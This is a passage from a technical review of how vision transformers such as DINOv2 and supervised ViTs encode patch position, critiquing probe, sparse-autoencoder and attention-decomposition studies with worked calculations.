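The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict a patch's exact cell from the content residual alone. Accuracy was at chance in every layer of both networks. They present this as a sanity check and acknowledge that the orthogonality holds by construction, but they conclude that the split separates position from content "without information leakage".

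A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) explains the score. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure, a method for removing a property from hidden vectors so that linear classifiers cannot detect it. The theorem applies when every class has the same average vector, as every cell does once its own average has been subtracted. Suppose a classifier computes the scores b + W res(x, p), and let L be a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. With a convex loss, the average loss over a cell's tokens is at least the loss at their average:

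average over x of L(b + W res(x, p), p) ≥ L(b + W · 0, p) = L(b, p)

The right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that ignores the token and always returns the scores b. Averaging over cells shows that no W gives a lower loss than the best such classifier. On a 14 by 14 grid, that classifier gives each cell a probability of 1/196, so its cross-entropy is ln 196 ≈ 5.28.

The argument doesn't depend on any fact about vision transformers and would work equally well for random numbers. It also holds exactly for a finite sample if the same images are used to compute the averages and train the probe, as appears to be the case here. Even if the probe overfitted and was tested on its own training tokens, it could not get below the constant's loss.

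Conversely, if no linear classifier can beat the constant predictor on cross-entropy, all the cell averages must be equal. A chance-level score therefore confirms only that the researchers subtracted the averages correctly.

*LEACE* also derives the smallest change that removes all linear information about a property when each example's true label is known. For grid cells, this change subtracts the cell's average and adds back the overall mean. The content residual differs from the result only by that overall mean.

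The theorem concerns loss, and accuracy can behave differently. In the two-image example, the residual entries sum to 2 and −2 for the left tokens and to 6 and −6 for the right tokens. A rule that answers "right" when the sum exceeds 4 is correct for three of the four tokens, although chance is one in two. Cross-entropy training does not find this rule because the loss from the rule's confident mistake on image B's right token outweighs the gains on the other tokens. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that scores that rank pairs of examples can also beat chance when the group averages are equal.

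### Where position could remain

Position can affect how widely the residuals spread. In the example, their squared length is 2 in the left cell and 18 in the right, so a readout that squares the entries can identify the cell every time.

Position can also remain in the relation between entries. Suppose one entry holds a content value a, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and a second entry holds a in left cells and −a in right cells. Both entries have an average of zero and the same variance everywhere, but their product is +1 on the left and −1 on the right. A network that does this has mixed position and content thoroughly, yet a linear probe trained on its residuals would score at chance.

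Vision transformers can produce both patterns. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to a vector that contains both position and content, so its output need not be the sum of a position effect and a content effect. Attention weights also depend on position. A patch at the border may average over fewer neighbours than one in the interior, which would change how much its token varies from image to image.

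To detect such traces, researchers would need a probe that can use squares and products, such as a small network with one hidden layer. The residual probes in the preprint were all linear. *What DINO saw* applied its nonlinear probe to whole tokens, which still contain the ordinary linear signal, so its result does not show whether such traces exist either.

A fair test would compute the cell averages on one set of images and train and test the nonlinear probe on others. The first set would have to be large, because an error in a cell's average leaves a small fixed offset in the new residuals, which even a linear probe could detect. The test would also need shuffled patches, because ImageNet objects tend to sit near the middle of the image. Central patches may therefore vary in different ways from those at the edge, and a nonlinear probe could use this difference even in a network without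 a position signal. *LEACE* covers only linear readouts, and conjectures that no edit can block every nonlinear readout without damaging the representation, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

When the photographs are unshuffled, the positional component includes both the network's position signal and whatever photographs typically show at that location. If the top row often shows sky, for example, the average token there partly reflects sky. Averaging over shuffled images would separate the position signal from this typical content.

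### From many dimensions to a sheet or a line

Each cell's positional component is a point, giving 196 points for the supervised network and 256 for DINOv2. The researchers plotted each network's points along their three directions of greatest variation. In DINOv2, the points formed a nearly flat sheet at every layer, with neighbouring cells next to each other. In the supervised ViT-B, the sheet had collapsed nearly to a line by layer 5. It looked the same from five viewing angles, so the shape was not an effect of perspective.

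After the collapse, the supervised network still encoded some information about both coordinates. Its exact-position accuracy was about 20% in the deepest layers, while a readout using only the row could pick the right cell at most 1 time in 14 (7.1%). The plots compare the size of the positional component in different directions, but a probe's accuracy depends on its size in each direction relative to how much content varies there. If the component varied ten times as far along one axis as along the other, a plot would show a thin strip, but the weaker axis would still be easy to decode wherever content hardly varied along it. The preprint shows the shapes as plots, and adding the share of variance in each direction would make the claim easier to assess.

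In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined position in DINOv2 in more detail, using the same type of network, a ViT-B with four registers, and one million ImageNet images. They recovered a vector for each position both by averaging the tokens at that position over all images and by training a linear classifier to predict the position and taking its weights. The two sets of vectors had similar dimensionality at each layer, and the researchers used the classifier weights for the rest of the analysis.

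Classifiers recovered the exact cell almost perfectly in early layers and still did so precisely up to layer 8, after which accuracy collapsed. The dimensionality of the position vectors fell steadily with depth and ended close to two. The researchers measured it with the stable rank, which is defined as

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix of position vectors and the other terms are the remaining ones. A line has a stable rank of 1, a flat square sheet has 2, and a code that gives each cell its own direction has a stable rank in the hundreds.

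Fel and colleagues compare the early layers to the brain's place cells, which respond to particular locations, and the last layers to neurons that represent a continuous value along an axis.

One preprint shows a sheet in early DINOv2 layers and the other finds many dimensions. They can both be right, because the three largest directions may form a sheet while much of the variation lies in directions that are not plotted. The preprints agree on the late layers, but this agreement is weaker evidence because both come from Harvard's Kempner Institute and study the same type of network.

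Compression to a sheet can explain why exact position becomes harder to decode while coordinates remain readable. Let V be the variance of the positional component. If each of DINOv2's 256 cells has its own direction, all cells are equally far apart, with a squared distance of about 2V. If the cells lie on a flat 16 by 16 grid with spacing d instead, each axis has a variance of 21.25d², so

V = 2 × 21.25 d² = 42.5 d²

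The squared distance between neighbouring cells is then V/42.5, about 85 times smaller than before, so neighbours are about 9 times closer together even though the component as a whole has not shrunk. If content varies by the same amount, a classifier will confuse neighbours far more often, but a regression can still recover the row and column from the two axes of the sheet. This fits the drop in DINOv2's exact-position accuracy and the fairly steady coordinate R² in *What DINO saw*.

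### What remains after removing the sheet

Researchers often display DINOv2's tokens as maps, colouring each patch by where its token lies along the three directions in which the image's tokens vary most. These maps usually show smooth regions that follow the outlines of objects. Fel and colleagues tested whether position produces this smoothness. On average, the position vectors matched roughly the third to fifth directions of greatest variation within an image, so other differences between tokens were larger.

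The researchers then projected tokens onto the directions orthogonal to the position vectors. Unlike subtracting the cell averages, this also removes any content that lies along the position directions. The coloured map of a rabbit photograph stayed smooth, and neighbouring patches were still connected. They conclude that the smoothness reflects image content.

The projection makes it unlikely that linearly readable position is the main cause of the smooth maps, but the evidence is a single example. Neighbouring patches in a photograph often belong to the same object, so their tokens should be similar even without position information. Position could also survive the projection in a nonlinear form, as it can in the content residual. Repeating the projection on shuffled patches would distinguish these explanations, since smooth maps would suggest leftover position and scattered maps would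 confirm that content is responsible.

### Position and content in attention scores

The decomposition can also show what attention compares. Before the softmax, and leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score between tokens i and j is

score(i, j) = hᵢᵀ W hⱼ

where W combines the query and key matrices of one head. Replacing each token with its three parts gives nine terms, of which four involve only position and content:

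content–content: resᵢᵀ W resⱼ

content–position: resᵢᵀ W posⱼ and posᵢᵀ W resⱼ

position–position: posᵢᵀ W posⱼ

A position–position term is the same for every image and could make a head attend to the patch on the left. A content–content term could make one part of an animal attend to another. The content–position terms could make a patch that shows an ear attend to the lower half of the image.

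Song and Zhong used a similar split to explain individual heads in GPT-2. The position–position term dominated in a head that attended to neighbouring words, and the content–content term dominated in one that attended to identical words.

For vision transformers, the researchers also broke W into modes with a singular value decomposition:

W = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each mode k compares one direction of the query token, uₖ, with one direction of the key token, vₖ, and σₖ sets its strength. A head has 64 modes. If a is the part of the query tokens in question and b the part of the key tokens, the energy of the mode for that pair is

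energyₖ(a, b) = σₖ² · Σᵢ (aᵢ · uₖ)² · Σⱼ (bⱼ · vₖ)²

In both networks, content–content and content–position terms together made up most of the energy, especially in deeper layers. DINOv2 had a larger content–position share than the supervised network at every layer and spread its energy over more modes. The researchers conclude that attention works mainly through content.

These shares need a baseline because energy depends on the size of the content and position parts as well as on how attention uses them. If position accounts for a share f of the tokens' variance, and W is random and so favours neither part, the expected shares of energy are (1 − f)² for content–content, 2f(1 − f) for content–position and f² for position–position.

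| Position's share of variance | Content–content | Content–position | Position–position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 20% | 64% | 32% | 4% |

A random head would also appear to work mainly through content. If position's share of the tokens rose from 10% to 20%, the content–position share would nearly double even if the head stayed the same. DINOv2's larger share could therefore be due entirely to position making up more of its tokens. Comparing the real W with random matrices on the same tokens would show how much the heads themselves contribute.

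According to the appendix, the researchers normalised each mode's energy by dividing it by the head's total for the same type of interaction. The energies for each type therefore add up to 1 within a head, so these values cannot show that content–content energy exceeds position–position energy. The comparison between types must rest on some other scaling, which the formulas do not specify.

The same scaling affects the finding that modes specialise. The researchers plotted all 9,216 modes of each network by their relative shares of position, content and overall-mean interactions, and most lay near a corner of the plot. Suppose a head has 100 units of content–content energy and 1 unit of position–position energy, and one of its modes has 5 units of the first and 0.5 of the second. That mode has 5% of the head's content–content energy and 50% of its position–position energy, so it looks like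 a position mode even though content contributes ten times as much to its scores. The plots may therefore show that different modes handle position and content, but not which of the two dominates a mode.

A term can also have energy without affecting attention. When the key contributes only the overall mean, the term adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, which doesn't change the softmax output. Researchers could measure the influence of one type of term by deleting it from the scores and recording how the attention weights and the network's output change.

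### The claim about shape

Earlier work found that DINOv2 is better than supervised networks at holistic shape processing, or recognising an object from the arrangement of its parts. The researchers propose that DINOv2's middle layers make this possible by keeping a two-dimensional map of the image while enriching each token's content.

The evidence for enrichment comes from correlations between layers. In DINOv2, the content residuals of early and late layers were much less alike than the full tokens, so a persistent positional component had made the layers look more similar than their content was. In the supervised network, early and late residuals remained highly correlated, and removing position made little difference. The researchers interpret this as limited refinement of local features. However, a low correlation shows only that the content changed, which doesn't establish that it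 came to include the rest of the object. The calculation also included the class and register tokens, and DINOv2 has five of these while the supervised network has one.

The proposal is plausible, since a network that combines parts into a whole needs some record of where the parts are. But comparing one network of each kind cannot establish it, because the networks differ in other ways, such as training data and patch size, which could explain the difference in shape processing equally well without involving the positional component. The preprint does not measure shape processing alongside the geometry or change the geometry to see whether shape processing suffers.

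Networks that break the usual pairing would be more informative. One is SAM, the ImageNet classifier trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (not the Segment Anything Model), whose exact-position accuracy stays high in the late blocks even though it was trained on class labels. If its positional component also remains a two-dimensional sheet, then under the proposal, it should process shapes better than other label-trained networks of similar accuracy. A direct test would flatten DINOv2's positional component to a line in the middle layers, by keeping only its direction of largest variance, and measure how well the network recognises shapes and textures. The proposal would be supported if shape recognition fell more than texture recognition, and if removing the same amount of variance from the content residual did not have the same effect.

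## Single channels and sparse features: is position stored separately?

A token could store position in a few directions that hold little else, or across many features that also describe the image. Researchers test this by removing the parts that carry the most positional information and measuring how much position a readout can still recover. In networks with added embeddings, about 20 features account for most of the grid-like similarity between tokens. With only those features subtracted, a linear classifier still identifies the exact cell of 57 to 93% of patches. Both results come from one unreplicated preprint.

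### Two hypotheses and their predictions

Suppose researchers pick k directions in a network's 768-dimensional token space, and let P be the matrix that projects a token h onto them. Removing the directions leaves

h′ = h − P h

If a few directions are dedicated to position, then for some small k, perhaps 2 or 20, a readout trained on h′ does no better than chance. A stricter version of this hypothesis adds that image content hardly varies along those directions, so the network loses only position information when they are removed. If position is instead spread out, many separate sets of directions each hold enough information to locate a patch, so removing the few most positional directions lowers accuracy only slightly.

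The test works only if researchers train a new probe after the removal. A probe trained before the removal fails when it loses the directions its weights depend on, even if other directions hold the same information.

A direction is also different from a channel, which is a single entry of the token. If a network stored the row number along a direction spread evenly over 384 channels, each channel would hold 1/384 of the signal's variance, and none would look positional. A dedicated direction may therefore exist even if every channel scores low, and if one channel scores high, there may still be copies of the signal elsewhere.

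### Ramp-like channels in DINOv2 and DINOv3

*What DINO saw* looked for position in the 384 output channels of DINOv2-S. It tried to predict four gradients across the image (left to right, top to bottom, diagonal and radial) from one channel at a time. A few channels were nearly pure gradients, and they kept their pattern on images as different as a satellite photograph and a micrograph of a nickel alloy. MAE also had such channels, but the supervised networks did not.

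The researchers then set DINOv2's four most positional channels to zero. Coordinate R² fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 on micrographs and from 0.89 to 0.88 on noise. A denoising layer that another group had trained for DINOv2's features lowered R² on micrographs slightly more, to 0.80. It weakened the horizontal gradient but strengthened the vertical one.

A simple model gives a sense of how much the four channels hold. Let channel j carry a coordinate with signal-to-noise ratio ρⱼ, and let the noise in different channels be independent. A regression on all of them reaches

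R² = S / (1 + S),  where S = Σⱼ ρⱼ

An R² of 0.86 corresponds to S = 6.1, and an R² of 0.84 to S = 5.3. On this estimate, the four channels hold about 15% of the total, roughly 14 times the share of four average channels, and the other 380 hold 85%. These figures are only a guide because real channels share much of their noise.

The drop may also be small because of which channels the researchers removed. Some of the ramp-like channels are radial, meaning they track distance from the centre. On a symmetric grid, that distance has no linear relation to the row or column, so blanking a radial channel can barely affect a coordinate regression. A more informative test would remove channels one by one, in order of how much each adds to that regression.

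A fine-tuning experiment gave further evidence that position is stored outside the four channels too. The researchers replaced DINOv2's learned position embedding with a fixed sine-and-cosine one and trained the network to reproduce its original outputs with the four channels blanked. The positional gradients returned, so the remaining channels must have contained enough positional information for the network to relearn them. However, the researchers judged that the gradients had returned by looking at coloured maps of the features, and reported no score.

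The researchers predicted a left-to-right gradient from single channels at each layer, averaging over 15 images. In DINOv2, position is initially spread across many channels, whose scores fall in later layers, as they do in the original DINO. DINOv3's channels instead become more positional with depth. The researchers attribute this difference to the networks' position signals. Both networks have a few channels that stand out from the rest.

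Across DINOv2's layers, the R² for decoding position from single channels falls, but the R² from all channels together stays fairly steady. Image content may grow in each channel and hide the position gradient, while a regression on all channels can cancel much of that content by weighting the channels against one another.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Since position may lie along directions that no single channel reveals, researchers also use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn their own set of directions. The type used in these studies computes

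z = TopK(A(h − b))

ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

The matrix A gives every feature i a score for the token h, and TopK keeps the largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The reconstruction ĥ adds up the directions dᵢ of the remaining features, each multiplied by its activation zᵢ, plus a constant vector b. Training adjusts A, b and the directions to make the reconstruction error

ε = h − ĥ

as small as possible. Because each token may use only a few features, the features often settle on recognisable properties, such as a colour, a curve or an animal's forehead.

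Mannes and colleagues trained one SAE for each of four ViT-Base networks with added embeddings, using the tokens that enter block 2 for 20,000 ImageNet images. Each SAE has 3,840 features, five times the token width, and uses 64 of them at a time. The reconstructions leave 11 to 14% of the tokens' variance unexplained.

### Features that tile the grid

To find positional features, the researchers averaged each feature's activation at every grid cell over many images. They then computed

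row selectivity = mean activation in the feature's most active row / mean activation over the grid

and did the same for columns. A feature that is equally active everywhere scores 1. One confined to a single row scores 14, and one confined to two equally active rows scores 7. For every cell, the researchers kept the most selective row feature and the most selective column feature among those that were especially active there.

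Many cells share the same features, so this procedure kept only 20 features in the supervised ViT-B, 18 in DINO, 20 in AugReg and 24 in SAM. In the supervised ViT-B, nine of the ten row features each cover one or two adjacent rows, and nine of the ten column features do the same for columns. Together, these 18 features divide the grid into ordered bands. The other two match only scattered cells.

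The researchers mapped the row and column features for one cell in each network on photographs of cockatoos, a golf cart and a volcano. Each feature was active in the same band on every photograph, and shuffling the patches did not move the band. SAM's row feature also had a second band lower in the image, and DINO's column feature was weak and diffuse.

The bands alone are too coarse to explain near-perfect exact-position accuracy. Nine row bands and nine column bands divide the 196 patches into 81 regions. If each feature were either on or off, a readout using only these features would have to guess the patch within each region, and it would be right for about 81/196 = 41% of patches. The finer information must lie in how strongly the features are active, or elsewhere in the token.

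*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found similar features with SAEs trained at every layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. In the supervised ViT's early layers, positional features were active in particular rows, columns or single patches. Those in deeper layers were more diffuse, which the researchers attributed to attention mixing the tokens. Together, the features covered the whole grid, but this does not show how precisely they locate a patch.

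Fel and colleagues found features in DINOv2 that resemble halves of an axis more than narrow bands. Three features were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a token lay on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Some pairs of features in the same SAE, such as left and right, also have nearly opposite directions. SAE activations are normally zero or positive, so an SAE would split a single left–right ramp into two features, one for each end.

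### What disappears when the features are removed

Mannes and colleagues set the positional features to zero at block 2, in order of selectivity, and trained a new classifier on what remained. The table gives exact-position accuracy in per cent, with patch contents shuffled.

| Tokens at block 2 | Supervised ViT-B | DINO | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 95.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
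| SAE reconstruction | 99.7 | 82.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random features zeroed | 99.1 | 83.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| 4 positional features zeroed | 95.9 | 58.7 | 95.0 | – |
| 8 zeroed | 60.5 | 28.4 | 64.7 | – |
| 12 zeroed | 44.0 | 18.2 | 53.7 | – |
| 16 zeroed | 33.2 | 6.6 | 36.8 | – |
| All zeroed (18 to 24) | 22.9 | 4.3 | 29.3 | 11.3 |

In the supervised ViT-B, zeroing all 20 positional features cuts accuracy from 99.7% to 22.9%, while zeroing 20 random ones leaves it at 99.1%. In SAM, accuracy is 77.5% after zeroing 7 features and 27.5% after zeroing 14.

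Random features are a weak control because most SAE features are rarely active. The median feature is active on fewer than 0.5% of tokens, whereas the positional features are active on 14 to 31%. The researchers therefore removed other sets of features, matched to the positional ones in how often and how strongly they were active. Accuracy stayed at 96 to 100%, so the loss from removing the positional features is not merely due to how active they are.

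Deleting the first four features has little effect on the supervised network and AugReg, partly because a readout can infer a missing band. If no row feature is active, the patch must lie in a row whose feature was deleted. This identifies the band if only one is missing, but only narrows it to the missing bands if there are several, which helps to explain why the losses grow after the fourth feature.

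SSDC behaves differently, with most of its drop occurring when the last few features are removed. A few remaining bands are enough to keep nearby tokens more similar than distant ones. With all the features removed, SSDC at block 2 is at most 0.22 in the four networks, compared with 0.47 to 0.76 in the original tokens.

Like SSDC, accuracy does not recover in later blocks. From block 2 onward it never rises by more than 1.5 points in any of the networks. In SAM it is still 11.7% at block 11, compared with 91.3% in the unedited network.

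### Rows and columns

Row and column position also have separate features. Mannes and colleagues zeroed only the row features or only the column features, then fitted regressions to predict the coordinates. The table shows R² for the coordinate whose features were zeroed.

| Network | Row R²: original | Row R²: row features zeroed | Column R²: original | Column R²: column features zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
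| Supervised ViT-B | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| DINO | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| AugReg | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| SAM | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

The other coordinate kept an R² of at least 0.92 in every case. In the supervised network, zeroing both sets together gave the same scores as zeroing each alone, so the row features apparently contain little information that could replace the column features. The separation is less strict in the other three networks, where a few features belonged to both sets.

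Position can still be decoded to a substantial degree from what remains. On a 14-cell axis, an R² of 0.52 for rows corresponds to a typical error of 2.8 rows, and an R² of 0.71 for columns corresponds to 2.2 columns. Some of the position information must therefore lie outside the features the procedure selected.

### Position in the reconstruction error

Editing features through an SAE changes the tokens in two ways. Besides deleting the chosen features, it replaces the original token with a reconstruction and so discards the error ε. Mannes and colleagues separated the effects by adding the error back. If S is the set of zeroed features, the edited token becomes

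h′ = ĥ − Σ_{i∈S} zᵢ dᵢ + ε = h − Σ_{i∈S} zᵢ dᵢ

The result is the original token with only the selected features removed. The next table gives exact-position accuracy in per cent, followed by SSDC, for the four combinations. These figures come from a later run, so they differ slightly from those in the earlier table.

| Network | Original | Only the error removed | Only the positional features removed | Both removed |
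|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 100.0 / 0.76 | 100.0 / 0.75 | 67.2 / 0.25 | 16.6 / 0.22 |
| DINO | 99.9 / 0.47 | 96.8 / 0.44 | 84.4 / 0.07 | 5.9 / −0.01 |
| AugReg | 100.0 / 0.75 | 99.9 / 0.74 | 93.2 / 0.09 | 28.4 / 0.04 |
| SAM | 100.0 / 0.55 | 100.0 / 0.54 | 57.0 / 0.23 | 8.8 / 0.21 |

In AugReg, removing the error lowers accuracy by 0.1 points and removing the features lowers it by 6.8, but removing both lowers it by 71.6. A classifier can use either source and fails mainly when it has neither. The fall from 99.7% to 22.9% in the supervised ViT-B therefore overstates how much of the readable position depends on its 20 features, because the SAE had already discarded another source.

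SSDC depends almost entirely on the features. Removing only the error lowers it by at most 0.03, while removing only the features lowers it about as much as removing both. The features thus hold the grid-like similarity but not all the information about which cell a patch occupies.

Another edit supports this. The researchers gave each patch the positional features of a different patch in the same image and kept the error. The features then pointed to the wrong cell, but a newly trained classifier still identified the right one for 50 to 90% of patches. When the features came from the same cell of another image, accuracy stayed at 97 to 100% and image classification barely changed. The features therefore seem to hold little image content, as the strict version of the dedicated hypothesis requires. That version also requires position to disappear when the features are swapped between cells,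 but the classifier could often still recover it.

The position information in the error ε may be what the SAE failed to capture, rather than a separate copy stored by the network. Each cell's embedding is a vector with 768 entries, and an SAE with 64 active features mainly captures the parts that vary most. It can use a shared band to represent what neighbouring cells have in common and leave the small differences between them in ε.

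The SAE's estimate of how strongly a band is present may also be wrong. If it captures 90% of the activation, subtracting the feature leaves 10% behind along the same direction, and a linear probe can amplify it. Researchers could check this by projecting out the features' directions. If a new classifier could still decode position, the remaining position information would have to lie along other directions.

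### Why the method fails on RoPE networks

The same approach did not work on the two RoPE networks that Mannes and colleagues tried. In naver ViT-B, passing the tokens through the SAE raised SSDC by up to 0.214 before they removed any feature. In the two networks with added embeddings where they made this comparison, the same step changed SSDC by about 0.06. When the SAE alone changes SSDC as much as it did in naver ViT-B, removing a feature cannot show what that feature contributes.

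The SAE probably raises SSDC because it leaves out small details that differ between neighbouring tokens, which makes their reconstructions more alike. The preprint does not test this explanation.

In DINOv3, by contrast, zeroing features lowered SSDC too little. The researchers had decided beforehand that an edit had to cut SSDC by 30% to be usable, but zeroing 22 features, the most they tried, lowered it only from 0.948 to 0.863, or about 9%.

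The search also found no banded features in the RoPE networks. Average selectivity was 5.2 to 9.8 in the networks with added embeddings, but the best features reached only 3.4 in naver ViT-B and 1.8 in DINOv3. Mannes and colleagues conclude that RoPE networks have no comparable features, though they acknowledge that the SAE is less reliable on these networks. They masked the RoPE rotations instead.

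Low selectivity does not rule out a dedicated position code, however. Consider a feature whose activation rises steadily from 0 in the first row to 13 in the last. It tracks the row perfectly, but its selectivity is only

13 / 6.5 = 2

because the activation averages 6.5 over the grid. The search favours bands and would give a low rank to a ramp. DINOv3's output channels contain ramps, according to *What DINO saw*, so its low scores at block 4 could reflect the shape of its position code instead of its absence. Ranking features by how well their activation predicts the row number would find both shapes.

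### Subspaces taken from a probe's weights

A probe's weights can also indicate which directions matter. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, applied this idea to DINOv2, MAE and iBOT, another network trained without labels. They studied the geometry of the scene, mainly how far each surface lies from the camera. Researchers could use the same method to study patch position, but these results are not evidence about it.

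The researchers trained a linear probe to sort each patch into one of 256 depth ranges, using tokens from four layers together. They then decomposed its weight matrix:

W = Σₘ σₘ uₘ vₘᵀ

Each vₘ is a direction in token space, and σₘ measures how strongly the probe's output depends on it. Zhou and colleagues kept only the tokens' components along the k strongest directions and ran the original probe on them without retraining it.

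With all directions, the share of depth estimates within 25% of the true value was 0.92 for DINOv2, 0.82 for iBOT and 0.60 for MAE. MAE reached over 98% of its own score with 32 directions, while DINOv2 needed at least 64. The researchers suggest that MAE makes only coarse depth linearly readable, so fewer directions suffice. At single layers, by contrast, DINOv2 did nearly as well with 8 directions as with all of them up to layer 11, while MAE lost accuracy with 8 at every layer.

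The strongest directions were also stable. Across three random initializations of the DINOv2 probe, the subspaces had a similarity above 0.93 for up to 16 directions, but little in common beyond 64. The main directions are therefore unlikely to be accidents of the probe's training.

As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed the top k directions and kept the rest. The probe's score fell below 0.18, about as low as with random directions, and they concluded that the depth information it used was largely confined to the top k. That conclusion concerns the probe more than the network. With V_k holding the removed directions, the old probe computes

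W(h − V_k V_kᵀ h) = Σ_{m>k} σₘ uₘ (vₘ · h)

so it can use only the directions it had weighted weakly. It would fail in the same way if the network held a second copy of the depth signal along directions the probe had ignored. Mannes and colleagues found position outside their features because they trained a new classifier after each edit. A new depth probe, trained on what remains after removing the top k, would show whether depth is redundant too.

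The choice of target also matters when applying the method to position. A regression that predicts row and column has only two weight vectors, so decomposing it yields at most two directions, even if the network spreads position across many more. A classifier for 196 cells is not limited to two, so the shrinking rank that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2's position classifiers is more informative than the rank of a regression would be.

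*INSID3*, a method for segmenting images with DINOv3, estimates positional directions without a probe. *DINO-KNN* (2026) describes the method as passing an image of random noise through DINOv3, taking the strongest singular directions of the resulting tokens, and projecting them out of the tokens of every other image. Noise has no layout, so much of the systematic variation between its tokens should come from position. However, the procedure as described does not first subtract the average token, so at least one direction may reflect what all the noise tokens have in common.

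*INSID3* (2026) reports that removing these directions suppressed positional bias without harming the features' ability to match corresponding points on objects in different photographs. This suggests that much of the useful content in DINOv3 lies outside its main positional directions. The removed directions may not hold all of the positional information, since a newly trained probe might still decode position from the remaining directions.

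### A compact code with a redundant remainder

In the networks with added position embeddings, the SAE features are "dedicated" to position in a limited sense. There are few of them, they depend on position and hardly at all on the image, and they account for almost all the grid-like similarity. However, position can also be decoded from elsewhere.

A small example shows how a minor part of the signal can still identify cells. Let the positional component have 100 units of variance, of which 90 form a flat 14 by 14 sheet. The other 10 give each cell its own direction, unrelated to its neighbours'. If neighbouring cells on the sheet are a distance d apart, then

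90 = 2 × 16.25 d²,  so d² ≈ 2.8

The cell-specific part puts any two cells at a squared distance of 2 × 10 = 20. For neighbours, that is about seven times what the sheet contributes, although the cell-specific part has only a ninth of the sheet's variance. For opposite corners, the sheet contributes about 940, far more than the cell-specific part.

Removing the sheet would destroy SSDC, because all cells would be equally far apart, but a classifier could still distinguish them. Removing the cell-specific part would leave SSDC almost unchanged, and the classifier would also keep working if content varied little along the sheet. The four networks behave much like this when researchers remove the features or the error.

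The example assumes a clean division that real embeddings may lack, and nobody has yet tested whether the selected features are sufficient by themselves. Mannes and colleagues deleted them but did not train a classifier on them alone. If such a classifier located nearly every patch, the features would contain a complete position code, and a second one would exist elsewhere. If its accuracy were only about 41%, the features would supply just the coarse grid, and exact position would depend on the rest of the token.

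## Whether position competes with image content

In many vision transformers, position becomes harder to decode in the later blocks, where the network also builds up information about the image's class. Content may be displacing position, but the two trends could also have separate causes. The clearest signs that content displaces position come from a small group of tokens, about 2% in the largest DINOv2 network. Other tokens can hold both position and content. Networks with added position embeddings also classify much worse when researchers give patches the wrong position.

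### Dimensions, variance and whole tokens

Position and content could compete for a token's dimensions, for its variance, or for the token as a whole.

Dimensions are plentiful. A code for row and column needs two directions out of 768, or 0.26% of the space. Two directions can even be enough for a linear classifier to name the exact cell. If the position vectors e_c form a flat grid, the classifier can find the one nearest to a token h by picking the cell with the largest score

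s_c = e_c · h − ½ ‖e_c‖²

The decoder identifies all 196 cells correctly as long as image content shifts the token by less than half the spacing between neighbouring cells along each axis of the grid. A network that gives every cell its own direction needs at most 195 directions besides the overall average, or about a quarter of the dimensions in the token's space.

Position information can fall as class information rises even if the two don't compete for capacity. Training may not reward keeping position, or attention may blur it. To show that one kind of information displaces the other, researchers would have to change the amount of one and measure the effect on the other.

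Competition for variance is more plausible, because layer normalisation rescales every token. If position has variance P and content has variance C, position's share of the normalised token is

P / (P + C)

Suppose P is 10 and C grows from 30 to 150. Position's share drops from 25% to 6.25%, and its amplitude after normalisation halves. An attention head with fixed weights then receives a position signal half as strong, although nothing has removed position from the residual stream.

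This does not necessarily make position harder to decode. A probe can double its weights to compensate, so decoding gets worse only when the new content varies along the directions that separate the cells. The similarity–distance correlation (SSDC) can fall whether or not decoding gets worse.

A network might also stop using a token to describe the token's patch and store other information there instead. That token would then lose both position and local content, while other tokens kept them.

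### Outlier tokens

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues first reported tokens that fit this description in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). In the largest DINOv2 network, which has 40 blocks, 2.37% of patch tokens had a norm (vector length) above 150 at the output, while most of the others had a norm below 100. These outliers became distinct around block 15 and appeared only after the first third of training. They tended to occur on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

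The researchers used linear models to compare the information in outlier and ordinary tokens.

| Test | Ordinary tokens | Outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-position accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Average distance from the true cell | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet classification accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Aircraft classification accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% |

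The classification tests represented each image by one randomly chosen token. Outlier tokens gave higher accuracy than other tokens on all 14 datasets, by 2 points on one collection of scenes and by more than 60 on aircraft, birds and cars. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store global information, and discards local information in the process.

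When the model misplaces an ordinary token, it usually picks a nearby cell, but its mistakes on outliers are often far off. Correct answers have a distance of zero, so the wrong ones are off by an average of 0.79/0.583 ≈ 1.4 cells for ordinary tokens and 5.09/0.772 ≈ 6.6 cells for outliers.

However, the position test may exaggerate the loss. The researchers seem to have trained one position model on all tokens and scored the two groups separately, so outliers would have made up only about 2% of the training data. If outliers encode position along different directions, the model would barely learn to use those directions. The pixel test has the same weakness, whereas the image-class test used a separate classifier for each group. Training a separate position classifier on outliers would make the comparison fairer, as would choosing ordinary tokens from equally plain patches.

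### A replication across six networks

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on the largest DINOv2 and extended them to five other networks. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and Swin and PVT are transformers that merge patches into a coarser grid in deeper layers. In each network, they labelled the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as outliers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

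| Network | Output grid | Position: ordinary | Position: outlier | Class: ordinary | Class: outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 37 × 37 | 45.5 | 7.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
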